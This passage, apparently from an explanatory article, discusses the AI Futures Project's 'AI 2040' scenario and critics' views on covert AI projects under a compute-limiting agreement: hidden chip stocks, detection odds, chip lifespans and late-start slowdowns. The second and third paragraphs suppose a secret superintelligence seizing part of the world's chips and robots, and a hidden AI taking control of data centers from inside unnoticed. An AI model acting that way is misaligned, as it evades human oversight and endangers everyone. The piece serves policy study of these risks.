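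He would control hardware instead, by destroying much of the existing stock along with the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but thinks it would make covert projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a project little advantage while everyone else has billions. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, a project with the same stock might improve its algorithms 10- to 100-fold during the 2030s and, by 2040, be a few years away from automating AI research.

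The critic is less afraid of this. He puts the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70%, and expects that governments that had blown up their own factories would bomb it. For a search lasting a decade, 70% is in line with the record of hidden weapons programmes. He also believes that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that received no new chips would have little working hardware by 2040. He thinks a secret superintelligence would be more dangerous under Plan A, where it could try to take over part of an enormous legal stock of chips and robots, than in a world where it first had to build them in view of satellites.

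The scenario includes a defence for the legal stock. China builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each power can seize the other's if the agreement collapses. This discourages an open breakout. It offers less protection against a hidden AI that gains control of those data centers from inside, because both governments might fail to notice in time to act.

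### The objection from a late start

All these estimates depend on the agreement starting early enough. AI 2040 places the start in 2029, about a year before AI would automate coding. According to Hamamoto, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI research had about a 50% chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028. If that happened, the agreement would begin during or after an intelligence explosion.

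The later a covert project starts, the less progress it has left to make. With an 18-fold slowdown, it needs 18 years if it starts when the open race has a year to go, nine years if the race has six months to go, and a year and a half if it has one month. This assumes that the project has the best current model when it goes into hiding. An American project might have that model, but a Chinese one would probably have to steal it.

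A year's delay would also increase the number of chips that could be hidden. At the scenario's rate of growth, the same share of the world's stock would then contain about 2.5 times as many chips, which on the model's figures would let a project work about twice as fast.

A reader's simulation, posted in reply to the slowdown estimate, shows a similar pattern. It combined a 90% cut to the leading developer's present and future compute with an attack on the chip supply chain. The cut delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if it came early, but by only six months if it came when training was nearly complete. The simulation models an attack on an open project rather than a project going into hiding, but in both cases the delay depends on how much work is left when the compute is lost.

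Another critic feared that a pause would use up America's whole lead, since everyone else would catch up to the permitted level and dozens of laboratories would be ready to race if the agreement failed. The scenario's defenders replied that the lead would be lost to a covert project only if nobody could detect one after the initial diversion, and they expect lie detectors and AI auditing to have solved the detection problem by 2040. That answer works if the agreement has ten years to develop such tools, but not if a covert project needs only a year and a half.

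The AI Futures Project calls its treatment of covert projects a current best guess and reports substantial remaining uncertainty. It says that "many on our team had different intuitions" during the writing. It has considered paying prizes for follow-up research. One of the questions it most wants answered is whether governments or companies could do something soon, before any agreement, that would make covert projects much less viable.
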